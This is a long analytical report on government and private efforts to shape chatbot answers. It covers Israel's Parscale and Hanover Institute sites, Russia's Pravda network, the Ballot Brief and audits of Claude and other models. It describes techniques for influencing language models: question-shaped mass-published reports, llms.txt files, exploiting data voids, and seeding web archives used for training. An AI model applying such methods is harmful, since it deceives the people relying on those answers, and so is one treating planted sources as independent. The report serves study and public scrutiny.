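On 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, the new attorney general, told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". She directed the Justice Department's FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, rules and guidance. Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026) compared this approach to the years before 2016, when the department rarely enforced the Act. Bondi also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, an FBI group that worked against covert foreign campaigns, as Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) reports.

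The department continued to apply the law. In the autumn of 2025, the White House said it would use FARA to investigate people with foreign ties who "foment political violence". Soon afterwards, the FARA Unit published 17 advisory opinions, possibly by accident, and then took them down, according to Covington's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes continued efforts to narrow the law's exemptions.

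The Justice Department sent mixed signals about FARA enforcement in late 2026. It issued a press release reminding the public of the criminal and civil penalties for failing to disclose foreign work. The law firm Wiley noted in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that there had been fairly little criminal enforcement since the previous year. The press release is probably the "unusual" announcement that Aaron and Hickey (2026) discussed in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a podcast of 25 September. But the department also deferred its prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst whom it had accused of working secretly for South Korea.

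Parscale's work is very different from espionage. He registered openly, and the likely faults in his paperwork are a late report and vague answers. If the FARA Unit objected, it could send a notice of deficiency, and Clock Tower X would have ten days to correct its filing. The unit would probably first send an unregistered influencer a letter of inquiry about the work. Criminal charges would be unlikely in either case under Bondi's policy, but it is not yet clear whether Blanche will keep it.

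## Who else is trying to shape what chatbots say?

Israel has at least one other contractor writing for chatbots. Russia publishes far more, and in the autumn of 2026 a small, little-known American website often turned up in chatbots' answers.

### Israel's second contractor

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that looks like a Washington think tank's. It is run by Piro, a New York media company owned equally by Timothy Piper and Daniel Rosenberg, a producer of Spike Lee's film *Inside Man*. Parscale has no known role in it, but the client and the route of the money are the same as in his campaign. Havas's German subsidiary hires Piro on behalf of LaPam, and Piro's contact is Eran Shayovich, the Foreign Ministry official who also oversees Clock Tower X's work.

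Havas has given Piro two work orders. The first, dated 30 April 2026, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and is attached to Piro's registration form, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The order sets aside $400,000 for making videos and $100,000 for measuring the results, and doesn't mention chatbots or a research institute. The Jerusalem Post reported that a second order, dated 20 July, added $100,000 in two monthly instalments for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Politico, which discovered the institute in August, linked the institute's articles to this second order.

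The larger sum has been attributed to the institute anyway. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* states that Piro has received $900,000 for its work. As The Jerusalem Post points out, the filings show what the orders were worth, not what Havas has paid, and they don't assign either order to the institute alone. If the $100,000 covered only the institute, the reports it published in its busiest nine days cost at most about $800 each.

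### 124 reports in nine days

Wullman (2026) writes in *124 reports in nine days*, an article for Ynet, that the Guardian counted 124 Hanover reports published between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words. The institute published 73 of them on 12 and 13 August. Nearly every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?"

Those 73 reports contain almost 354,000 words. Writing them in those two days would have taken about 88 people, each finishing 2,000 words a day. Piro could have prepared the reports earlier and released them together, so the speed alone doesn't prove that software wrote them. But 404 Media reported that Pangram, an AI detector, judged three of them to be entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 reports through another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 as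 AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but they are unlikely to be wrong about all of these reports.

Hanover's reports have no bylines. It says this is because the subject attracts harassment and because readers should judge the sources instead of the author. Harassment is a risk for people who write about Israel. However, the Guardian found no sign that the institute is a legal entity anywhere, and the institute's terms of use refer to the laws of the state where it is "established" without naming the state.

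The site also has an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide that makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro built the site with Res, a startup with the slogan "Get recommended by AI" that studies how chatbots find their sources. According to NoonPost, Res advertises that it published about 70 pieces for a cybersecurity company over six weeks and raised the share of questions for which chatbots mentioned the company from 14% to 75%, but only Res has measured this increase.

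Rosenberg told Politico that Israel had hired Piro to counter misinformation with verified information. A month earlier, he had written on LinkedIn that his firm had spent months "reverse-engineering" how chatbots build their answers. Both statements can be true, but only the LinkedIn post explains why the institute publishes so much and in this form.

### How Hanover handles evidence

Hanover's reports cite respectable sources, including Amnesty International, the World Bank, the UN and the Palestinians' own statistics office. They are slanted mostly in how they weigh those sources. When human rights organisations accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid, the reports often note that no court has issued a final verdict. The Guardian found this point in 20 of the 124 reports, Wullman writes.

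The lack of a verdict is worth mentioning once, but it is weak evidence that an accusation is wrong, because international courts take years to reach one. One report, on starvation in Gaza, argues that another organisation reaching the same conclusion doesn't make it an "adjudicated finding". The same could be said of nearly every accusation made during a war. A chatbot that raised this objection to accusations against Israel but not to those against Russia would fail the consistency test that Abboud and colleagues used.

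In other respects the reports are fairer than their critics suggest. In 55 of them, Hanover warns that the source of casualty and aid figures is "a party to the events", and it applies this warning to Israeli figures as well as Palestinian ones. Some reports contradict Israel's government. One describes a theory Netanyahu has promoted, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, as "weak and full of exceptions". Another, on whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world, cites a 2022 poll in which only 47% of Israeli Jews said it was.

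The evidence on antisemitism draws on fewer sources than the number of footnotes suggests. A single 2022 study of comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media is cited 454 times across 88 reports.

Hanover also publishes what it presents as its own research. In a study of the 36 most-watched explainer videos on Israel and Gaza, Hanover Institute (2026) counted 50 cases, across 19 videos, where the narrator took a side on a contested question. Responsible Statecraft reports that most of these favored the Palestinian narrative, though according to the study they cluster in advocacy channels on both sides. *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (Hanover Institute, 2026) compares how ChatGPT and Reddit's search responded to 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit results affirming it outnumbered those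 rejecting it by about seven to one. If that is right, ChatGPT was already giving good answers on this subject without Hanover's help.

### What Hanover discloses

Hanover is more open about its funding than the Parscale websites are. The foot of every page names Piro, Havas and LaPam, and the institute says it is government-funded and therefore doesn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". But the site originally claimed to have no outside funding, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026), an article in the left-wing Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972.

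It is unclear who founded the institute or when. The filings do not name a founder. The Rothschild report is dated 7 July, and NoonPost found a page dated 26 June, both before the $100,000 order. Piro may have started the site under the first order, someone else may have started it, or the pages may not have gone online on those dates.

Hanover also says that its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve findings. Piro's contracts seem to conflict with that. The July order is for content about Israel and other subjects that the client and the Foreign Ministry identify, and the April order pays Piro to manage a "content review and approval process". Neither order mentions Hanover, so the institute could be an exception, but the contracts do not guarantee the independence it claims.

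It also says that it files every report with the Justice Department. By 4 September, the department had numbered 60 documents of Piro's campaign material, fewer than half the number of reports Hanover had published by mid-August. One document could contain several reports, so this doesn't prove that any are missing.

### Which chatbots cited Hanover

When Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, both cited Hanover. Politico published its article on 14 August, only eight days after the mass publication began, so the chatbots must have retrieved the new reports from the web.

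The Jerusalem Post later asked four chatbots whether Israel's army was the most moral. Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, and Grok gave no sources. The question is almost identical to one of Hanover's headlines, which made it an easy test for the institute, but neither Claude nor Gemini cited it.

Neither newspaper published a citation rate, so it is unclear from these tests whether chatbots cite Hanover more often than the Parscale websites. The only clear difference is that ChatGPT cited Hanover within days, while no published test has found it citing a Parscale site in answer to an ordinary question. This may be because Hanover's headlines are closer to what people ask, or because Politico tried more questions than Axios did.

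### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network has nearly 300 active websites that pose as ordinary news outlets. They published 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day, and repeated 115 false claims, according to the rating company NewsGuard. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on disinformation, considers it almost certain that the network exists to shape language models' answers. The American Sunlight Project, another research group, calls the practice "LLM grooming".

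DFRLab reported in April 2026 that Common Crawl, the open web archive, held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 from its English-language site a year later. That site lists its pages in a directory, which helps crawlers. The 40,000 articles are a tiny part of the archive, but they are roughly 40 times the number of captures Drop Site found for the Parscale websites.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that continues whatever text it receives. Researchers can enter an article's first sentence and see whether the model produces the rest. But the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the researchers tested it on older propaganda from other sources.

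The results varied widely. The model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Glassbridge, a Chinese network, failed because many of its pages load their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it saved those pages without their text.

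DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and often depends on chance. But it predicts that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers, which is more confident than its evidence supports. Doppelgänger had about ten times as many archived pages as the Parscale websites but left no trace that DFRLab could find, so the 912 captures of Parscale's pages are weak evidence that any model has learned from them.

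### NewsGuard's test of Claude

Retrieval is a separate problem. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez tested it for NewsGuard in late April (*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, 2026). They gave the free version of Claude ten false claims from Russian propaganda and ten from Iranian state media or Iran's supporters. For each claim, they wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it.

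Claude repeated false Russian claims in three of the 20 answers to the first two kinds of prompt, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In one answer, it confirmed the false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to escape the draft. Its sources included a Pravda site aimed at Slovakia. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths in about four years from illegal crossings at all of the country's borders.

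In seven earlier audits, between March 2025 and February 2026, Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in response to only 4% of similar prompts. It had also repeated false information less often than the other nine chatbots NewsGuard tests. Marchl and colleagues call the change a sharp increase.

Three answers are limited evidence for that. If Claude's rate were still 4%, a test of 20 prompts would produce three or more such citations about one time in 23. A real change is therefore fairly likely, but its size is very uncertain, because three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The 20 prompts also covered only ten claims, so one badly handled claim could count twice.

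Claude did slightly worse on the Iranian claims, giving false information in four of 20 answers. For example, it repeated a story that China had announced new oil deals in yuan with Gulf countries. This partly supports Parscale's argument that false Iranian claims were spreading and needed an answer, though many of his team's articles about Iran had little to do with correcting them.

Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that press coverage might be part of the problem. Articles that expose the Pravda network often link to it, and search engines tend to rank a site higher when other sites link to it. If he is right, reporters who link to allyvia.org or the Hanover Institute could make chatbots more likely to find those sites.

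### Why one study found 70%

The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that assesses websites for disinformation, found a much higher rate. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128.

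The researchers looked for data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, and asked chatbots about the sites' claims. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry said in July that it had, and GDI says that it had not. Newspapers seldom report that a village has not changed hands, so a chatbot that searches for the answer finds mostly Russian state media.

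The percentages therefore measure how often a chatbot repeats a Kremlin claim when hardly anyone else has written about the subject. Most questions about the war don't fall into such a data void. Suppose one in 50 does, and a chatbot repeats Kremlin claims in 70% of its answers to those questions and 2% of its answers to the rest. Its overall rate would be about 3.4%. All of these inputs except the 70% are invented, but they show why it would be misleading to say that Claude repeats Russian propaganda in seven out of ten answers about Ukraine.

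GDI also uses "repeat" broadly. Asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, named Sputnik and TASS as its sources and said it had found no independent confirmation. Many people would call that a good answer, but answers like it count towards the 70%. GDI separately reports the share of repeated claims that each model treated in each way. Multiplying those shares by the overall repeat rates shows how common each treatment was overall.

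| Share of all 128 answers | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without a judgement | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |
| Total that repeated it | 70% | 71% |

The two models look equally bad in the headline figures, but Claude was much better at warning the user. It still presented a contested or false claim as true in about one in five answers, which is a poor result.

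The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from 16 questions, and choosing a few different ones could have changed the result a lot.

### Is "grooming" the cause?

GDI's study covers Kremlin-aligned sources in general, so its figures do not measure the Pravda network's success. The Volnoye claim was a routine military announcement carried by news organisations much older than chatbots, and it could get into Claude's answer without a website designed for language models. This fits the 2025 conclusion of Alyukov and colleagues that gaps in reliable information explain most references to Pravda sites better than deliberate grooming does.

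NewsGuard's older results also suggest that volume alone isn't enough to groom a chatbot that searches the web. The network had published millions of articles by the end of 2025, but Claude cited the network's sites in support of a falsehood only twice in the seven audits up to February 2026.

The story about the Tisza river is harder to explain as just a gap in coverage. It came from Matryoshka, a Russian operation that impersonates credible sources, and 11 Pravda sites then spread it. An invented event has no honest coverage until somebody debunks it, so whoever makes up the story also creates the data void. In such cases the Pravda network probably does help get the falsehood into chatbots' answers, because it gives them several apparently separate sources for it.

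It is still unclear how much the network adds to the influence that the rest of Russia's media has on chatbots. Researchers could find out by comparing how often chatbots repeat invented stories that appeared on Pravda sites and similar ones that appeared only in other Russian outlets. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

### The Ballot Brief

The best-measured case involves a little-known website called the Ballot Brief, not a government. Before the American elections of November 2026, the Washington Post tested where chatbots got their information about candidates. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Copilot cited it in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*).

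Ben Torres Ezrick, the site's founder, was frustrated with hunting for information about candidates, so he used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of them from the web. He hoped the site would attract chatbots as well as people. He says Microsoft's AI systems referred to it more than 680,000 times over 30 days in September and October. Parscale's team has refused to publish comparable data.

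At first, Claude tended to cite established voter guides from nonprofits. In the Post's second round of tests, it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). A chatbot that doesn't cite a site one month may cite it often soon afterwards, which is a reason not to read too much into the Washington Examiner's failure to find the Parscale websites in March.

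The Post found numerous mistakes on the site, which merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error about Husted. Two other new websites, also tiny and almost entirely dependent on AI, often appeared in chatbots' answers about voting. AI had generated 16% of the sources the chatbots cited, according to *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), a summary of the Post's article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

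Werdmuller, who writes about technology and the media, worries about Ezrick's politics because Ezrick's last job was marketing chief of Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right. But the errors quoted from the Post look like carelessness, and Werdmuller gives no example of a profile that favors Republicans. The stronger worry is that Ezrick, or anyone who bought the site from him, could slant the profiles once chatbots depend on them.

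Thousands of candidates run for minor offices and few pages cover them all, so a website with a page on nearly every candidate had little competition as a source for chatbots, even if some of its pages were wrong. For another article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The guides often contained errors, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

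Political candidates have also taken an interest in shaping chatbots' answers. Reuters obtained a proposal that Visigent, a Texas firm, wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages suited to chatbots, buying space on websites that chatbots already cite, and revising the material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform, according to the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. It is unclear whether the campaign accepted. Visigent's chief executive defended such work much as Stouffer defends his, arguing that without the right information nobody knows what AI will "grab onto".

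### What goes with being cited

| | Parscale websites | Hanover Institute | Pravda network | Ballot Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Israel, through Havas and Clock Tower X | Israel, through Havas and Piro | Pro-Kremlin; funding unclear | Private founder |
| Disclosure | Label, usually at the bottom of the page | Label on every page, plus a page on funding | Sites pose as ordinary news | Founder speaks openly about the site |
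| Authorship | No published test for AI writing | Very probably AI, without bylines | Uses AI tools | AI agents, tiny team |
| Volume | Hundreds of posts | 124 reports in nine days | 6.3 million articles in 2025 | Profiles of thousands of candidates |
| Accuracy | Mixed; at least one large exaggeration | Real sources, selective weighing | Repeated 115 false claims in 2025 | Numerous factual errors |
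| Measured citation | No rate; Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini have used the sites | No rate; ChatGPT and Perplexity have cited it | 8% of 416 answers in Alyukov and colleagues' 2025 test | ChatGPT 22%, Copilot 75% |

The number of pages a source publishes doesn't seem to explain much about how often chatbots refer to it. The Pravda network is by far the largest of the four, but chatbots referred to it in only 8% of answers, even though the researchers based all their questions on Russian disinformation. The Ballot Brief had far fewer pages, but chatbots referred to it at a much higher rate. Accuracy doesn't appear to be a requirement either, and Hanover appeared in ChatGPT's answers despite its disclosure and AI authorship.

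The Ballot Brief's main advantage was probably that it answered common questions that few other pages covered. Al Jazeera's large free archive gave it a similar advantage in chatbots' answers about Gaza, even though many other outlets cover the subject.

Whether an influence campaign appears to work may also depend on which chatbot a reporter uses. Copilot, which had produced nearly all the Pravda references in the 2025 test, cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT did. Perplexity drew on both Allyvia and Hanover.

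However, these are only four cases, and the two known rates are not directly comparable. The Post asked about an election, which is the Ballot Brief's entire subject, while Alyukov and colleagues asked about particular false stories, a year and a half earlier. Nobody has scored the four for accuracy on a common scale. The selection is also biased, because reporters write about obscure websites that chatbots cite and seldom hear of the ones that chatbots don't cite. If hundreds of sites with the same features never appear in an answer, those features explain very little about why chatbots cite a site.

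If the campaign's influence depends on unmet demand for information, the Parscale websites are usually badly placed. Common questions about Gaza already have thousands of answers, and few people ask the narrow ones. A sudden event of interest to millions, such as the war with Iran, would suit the campaign better, but the Washington Examiner found no citations of the websites when it ran searches in the first weeks of that war.

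## How did politicians, critics and Israeli officials react?

The biggest political row over the campaign was about Iran and paid influencers, not chatbots. In July 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused Israel of funding attacks on his negotiations with Iran, though nobody has published evidence that Parscale's money paid for them. Israeli officials complained that Parscale had taken a lot of money while Israel's reputation kept getting worse. There was a smaller dispute over whether the campaign's websites, with pages written for chatbots, were manipulation or ordinary publicity.

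### Vance and the Iran deal

The United States and Iran reached an interim deal on 17 June 2026, three and a half months after the war began. Vance, who had led the negotiations, promoted the deal on television. The deal immediately split Trump's supporters. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) described a rebellion against it by Republican hawks who had cheered the war. Israeli officials also criticised the deal openly, and Vance hit back within two days, according to Oneindia's *Vance Slams Israeli Officials Who Criticised Iran Deal* (2026).

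By mid-July the US-Iran deal had collapsed. i24NEWS's *VP Vance accuses some in Israel of online campaign against the US-Iran deal* (2026) reported that Iran had attacked commercial ships again and that the United States had resumed its strikes and its blockade.

Time published its article about Parscale on 14 July. A senior US official had noticed similar posts attacking the deal and concluded that someone was coordinating them, according to Ynet's summary. One Trump official suspected Parscale, Common Dreams reported. An intelligence official told Time that the case was unusual because it targeted the president's own political base.

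Vance's interview on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the United States, came out the next day. Vance said he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that some people in the Israeli government wanted to steer the United States away from negotiations. This is plausible, since Israeli officials had publicly attacked the deal. He went further and described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the talks, and said that people who had received Israeli money were attacking him "viciously", according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance says Israeli funded campaign attacked him over Iran deal*.

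Vance cited the Time article as evidence that the attacks were paid for, saying it "lists a bunch of people" on Parscale's payroll. Ynet's summary of the article names only Eyal Yakoby, who said he took money to fight antisemitism. Time's sources suspected a paid campaign against the deal, and Vance presented their suspicion as fact. As vice president, he can presumably see intelligence about foreign influence operations, but he cited none. His office declined to comment to the Washington Examiner.

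Vance told Rogan that Israel and other countries try to sway the United States all the time, which he called "the nature of the beast". He objected to American leaders letting this influence affect their judgment, not to the influence as such. By that standard, there would be little wrong with the chatbot websites themselves.

Parscale replied that there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration, and that everything he did was in his public filings. The filings only partly support him. Press accounts of the dispute don't cite any filed article that attacks the deal, but the filings might not show what an influencer posted after taking money from another company. His denial also covers only his own actions. Both the denial and part of Vance's complaint would be true if an influencer took Parscale's money to write about antisemitism and then attacked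 the deal unprompted.

The fullest defence of Parscale came from Dominic Green, a columnist for The Jewish Chronicle in London. In *Vance's rambling about Israeli conspiracies...*, Green (2026) points out that Time did not itself claim that the deal was a target. He adds that Parscale had registered openly, months before the war, and that people opposed the deal because it was obviously bad, not because Israel paid them. The rebellion among Republican hawks makes his last point persuasive. The timing is a weaker argument, because Parscale's team began publishing about the war within days of its start. Green also leaves out the officials' suspicions, which were the main news in Time's article.

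The officials could help settle the matter by publishing the posts they found suspicious, with timestamps. Researchers could then compare influencers who had taken Israeli money with unpaid conservatives with similar views. If the paid group had turned against the deal earlier, or in more uniform language, Vance's charge would be much stronger.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican whom pro-Israel groups had tried to unseat, told the Examiner that Vance "might be getting a taste of what I got". He said that Israel pays influencers to go after anyone who threatens its American subsidies. However, the efforts against Massie that the Examiner mentions came from pro-Israel groups, which American donors can fund without the Israeli government's involvement. Massie also accused Vance of distancing himself from the administration's policy to stay "viable in 2028".

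Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, cited the Time article as proof of an Israeli campaign to "bamboozle" Washington into war, and said Israel was using American taxpayers' money to silence its critics. The known payments came from the Israeli government through Havas, and Araghchi offered no evidence that American aid had funded them. Time noted that Iran also runs influence operations in the United States.

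Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how Parscale, a registered foreign agent, could also be running the second-largest conservative talk network, according to Ynet's account of the Wall Street Journal investigation. "Running" is an exaggeration, since Parscale is chief strategy officer of the network, Salem, and David Santrella is its chief executive. Santrella answered that Salem's hosts say what they think and don't read "someone else's script". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest Bannon raised.

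### What Israeli officials have said

The harshest Israeli criticism came from an unnamed official who knew about the arrangement. "We are pissed at Brad Parscale," the official told Time, adding that Israel had paid him a lot of money and that "things have only gotten worse".

The ministry's spending suggests a more favorable view. In June, about a month before that quote appeared, Havas agreed to triple Clock Tower X's monthly payment. Perhaps officials disagreed about Parscale, or the ministry thought a failing effort needed more money. The official may also have been looking for someone to blame for a decline that had much larger causes.

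Israeli leaders have publicly defended publicity work in general. Netanyahu told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in May that the fall in American support "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media". The correlation is weak evidence that social media caused the fall, because any two things that change steadily over the same years will correlate. Netanyahu's explanation also leaves out the war in Gaza. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar spoke in late 2025 of budgeting more than $700 million to "shape consciousness" and improve Israel's image around the world.

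Neither statement explains the chatbot work. The Foreign Ministry did not respond to Axios or give the Journal an interview, and the Israeli embassy did not respond to the Examiner. Parscale and Stouffer, who both have a financial interest in the websites, have therefore done most of the work of defending them publicly.

### The argument over the websites

Parscale defends the campaign by saying that he discloses the work and uses it to correct falsehoods. He told the Washington Examiner in March that his team was answering false Iranian claims, and he rejected the label "foreign influence campaign". Stouffer adds that the team only makes facts available, which AI systems may or may not use. In an otherwise critical article, the Examiner acknowledged that Parscale and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents, some of whom never register.

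Israel's allies also told the Journal that the campaign is necessary to counter campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. Other governments spend heavily to influence American opinion, as Qatar has for years. But Nick Cleveland-Stout, who studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute, told the Journal that Israel was on course to spend more than any other country on influence work in the United States that the federal government knows about. That comparison leaves out covert campaigns, so it may understate what countries such as Russia and Iran spend.

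Craig Holman, who works on government ethics at Public Citizen, told the Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said they ranged from direct contacts with Congress to paid influencers, and that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results.

The method is less new than Holman suggests. In 2006, liberal American bloggers linked to unflattering articles about Republican candidates to raise those articles in Google's results, and companies now routinely pay for generative engine optimisation. It is more unusual for a government to cover chatbots' answers in a contract that anyone can read. Holman objects more broadly to the combination of methods, since a person could get a text from "Friends for Peace", check its claims with a chatbot and receive Israel's argument again from Allyvia.

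Margaret DeReus directs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, an American group that promotes Palestinian perspectives. She told 404 Media that Israel was funding a "disinformation and propaganda machine" to manipulate Americans. She was referring to the Hanover Institute, not Parscale's websites, although her criticism could apply to both. "Propaganda" is a reasonable word for Hanover's selective reports, but "disinformation" fits less well, because the reports cite real sources and sometimes contradict Israel's government. DeReus also said that the effort "isn't working" and that no amount of chatbot manipulation could reverse growing support for Palestinian freedom. If she is right, the effort does less harm than the word "machine" implies, though it could still be wrong to try to mislead people.

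Some criticism has come from the Israeli press. Porath, in +972, calls the campaign a "flailing chatbot army" and argues that Israel turned to it because it could no longer rely on traditional lobbying. Wullman reports in Ynet, a mainstream Israeli outlet, that critics think the campaign might shape chatbots' answers while Israel's standing with Americans keeps falling. Both articles treat the campaign as a poor substitute for whatever would restore American support.

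The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the campaign in its AI incident monitor, which uses news coverage to track harm from AI. The entry, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, classifies the campaign as an "incident" on the grounds that it had directly affected chatbots' answers and so harmed communities. But the OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view. Because the entry was generated automatically from press reports, it is not independent evidence. The OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to harm, "hazard", would fit better, because nobody has shown that the websites changed what chatbots told people.

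### Four ways to judge it

"Manipulation" can mean many things, so it helps to ask whether the final reader can see who paid, whether the content is true, whether the method would still work if readers knew about it, and whether it pushes out better sources.

The campaign is weakest at telling readers who paid for it. Parscale is right that his filings name Israel, and Drop Site News noted that each website has a disclosure at the bottom. But the filings mainly help journalists and officials, and the disclosure often doesn't appear in a chatbot's answer.

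Responsibility for this is shared. Chatbots could tell users who funds a source, and some did when Drop Site asked about Paxpoint by name. But Parscale's team chose the names and wrote the pages, and could have mentioned Israel in every headline.

Some of the campaign's articles are accurate, but others are misleading, such as one claiming that most of Gaza's journalists had terrorist ties. Parscale has a point about false Iranian claims, since NewsGuard found that Claude repeated several of them in spring 2026.

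The articles can be wrong even on apparently safe subjects. Axios quotes Fact Signal on how "Hamas's terrorist designation reflects global consensus". The United States and the European Union list Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but the United Nations, Russia and China do not. The accurate claim, that many Western governments list it, would have supported Israel's argument almost as well. Critics have picked out the worst articles, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. Fact-checkers would need to review a random sample to find out.

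Ordinary advertising usually still works when people know who paid for it, as they do with car commercials. A good argument for the alliance with Israel would also still be good if it were labeled as coming from Israel's government. But people who ask a chatbot a political question probably expect a summary of independent sources, and many would trust the answer less if it began "According to a website funded by Israel's government".

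Names such as "Friends for Peace" and descriptions such as "Research & Education Platform" suggest that the team saw some advantage in looking independent. But plenty of American advocacy groups have equally bland names, so these don't prove an intent to deceive. Researchers could measure the advantage by showing two groups of people the same chatbot answer, naming the sponsor to only one group, and then asking both about Israel. If the answer persuaded both groups equally, hiding the sponsor would matter much less than critics believe.

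Whether the websites displace better sources depends on what the user asks. A chatbot usually cites only a few pages, so a link to Allyvia can replace a link to another site. Better sources exist on the benefits of military cooperation, including the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports on aid to Israel for members of Congress of both parties. But Allyvia may have the only detailed page on an obscure joint project, and a one-sided answer may be more useful than none. Supporters of Israel could also argue that displacing Al Jazeera would only replace one government-funded source with another.

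That argument gets weaker as more governments adopt it. If Israel, Qatar and Iran each published thousands of pages to offset the others, independent reporting would make up a smaller share of what a chatbot found. Its answers would not necessarily be balanced either, because the best-funded government could publish the most.

The websites are closer to undisclosed advertising than to either of the usual descriptions. Israel has the same right as other governments to argue its case, and its campaign is far more open than Russia's Pravda network. But the people the chatbot work is meant to influence often can't tell that they are reading Israel's case, so "manipulation" is a fair word for that work, even when the facts in an article are correct.

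### American opinion during the campaign

A Pew Research Center survey found that 60% of American adults had an unfavorable view of Israel in March 2026, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US-Israel rift widens as Vance steps up criticism*. Pew usually surveys several thousand people for such questions, so a seven-point change is too large to be chance.

Coverage of the campaign still cited that survey in July. Time reported that month that support for Israel had kept falling among younger Republicans, the group Parscale had said he could reach. Vance told Rogan it was "a simple and obvious fact" that Israel was losing the battle for American public opinion.

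American support for Israel was falling well before Parscale's contract. The share of conservatives under 50 with a negative view of Israel rose from 35% to 50% over three years, according to Pew figures in Michigan Public's *Support for Israel among U.S. conservatives is starting to crack* (2025). Among all adults, Pew found that 42% had an unfavorable view in 2022 and 53% did in 2025, a rise of almost four points a year. If that trend had continued, the 2026 figure would have been about 57%.

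The actual result was three points worse, but Parscale shouldn't be blamed for the difference. Between the two surveys, a UN-backed monitoring system declared a famine in and around Gaza City, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Either event could easily have changed opinion more than a publicity campaign would.

The survey is also a poor test of the contract because about two thirds of the $46.5 million was for April to October 2026, after Pew had finished asking its questions.

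Pew found that 60% of Americans had an unfavorable view of Israel, but it is unknown what that figure would have been without the campaign's work in the months before April. If it would have been 62%, the campaign improved Israel's position by two points, even though its rating fell. If it would have been 58%, the campaign made things worse by two points. The campaign may also have had no effect. The Israeli official who complained to Time compared Israel's position with the past, but the relevant comparison is with what it would have been if Israel had not hired Parscale.

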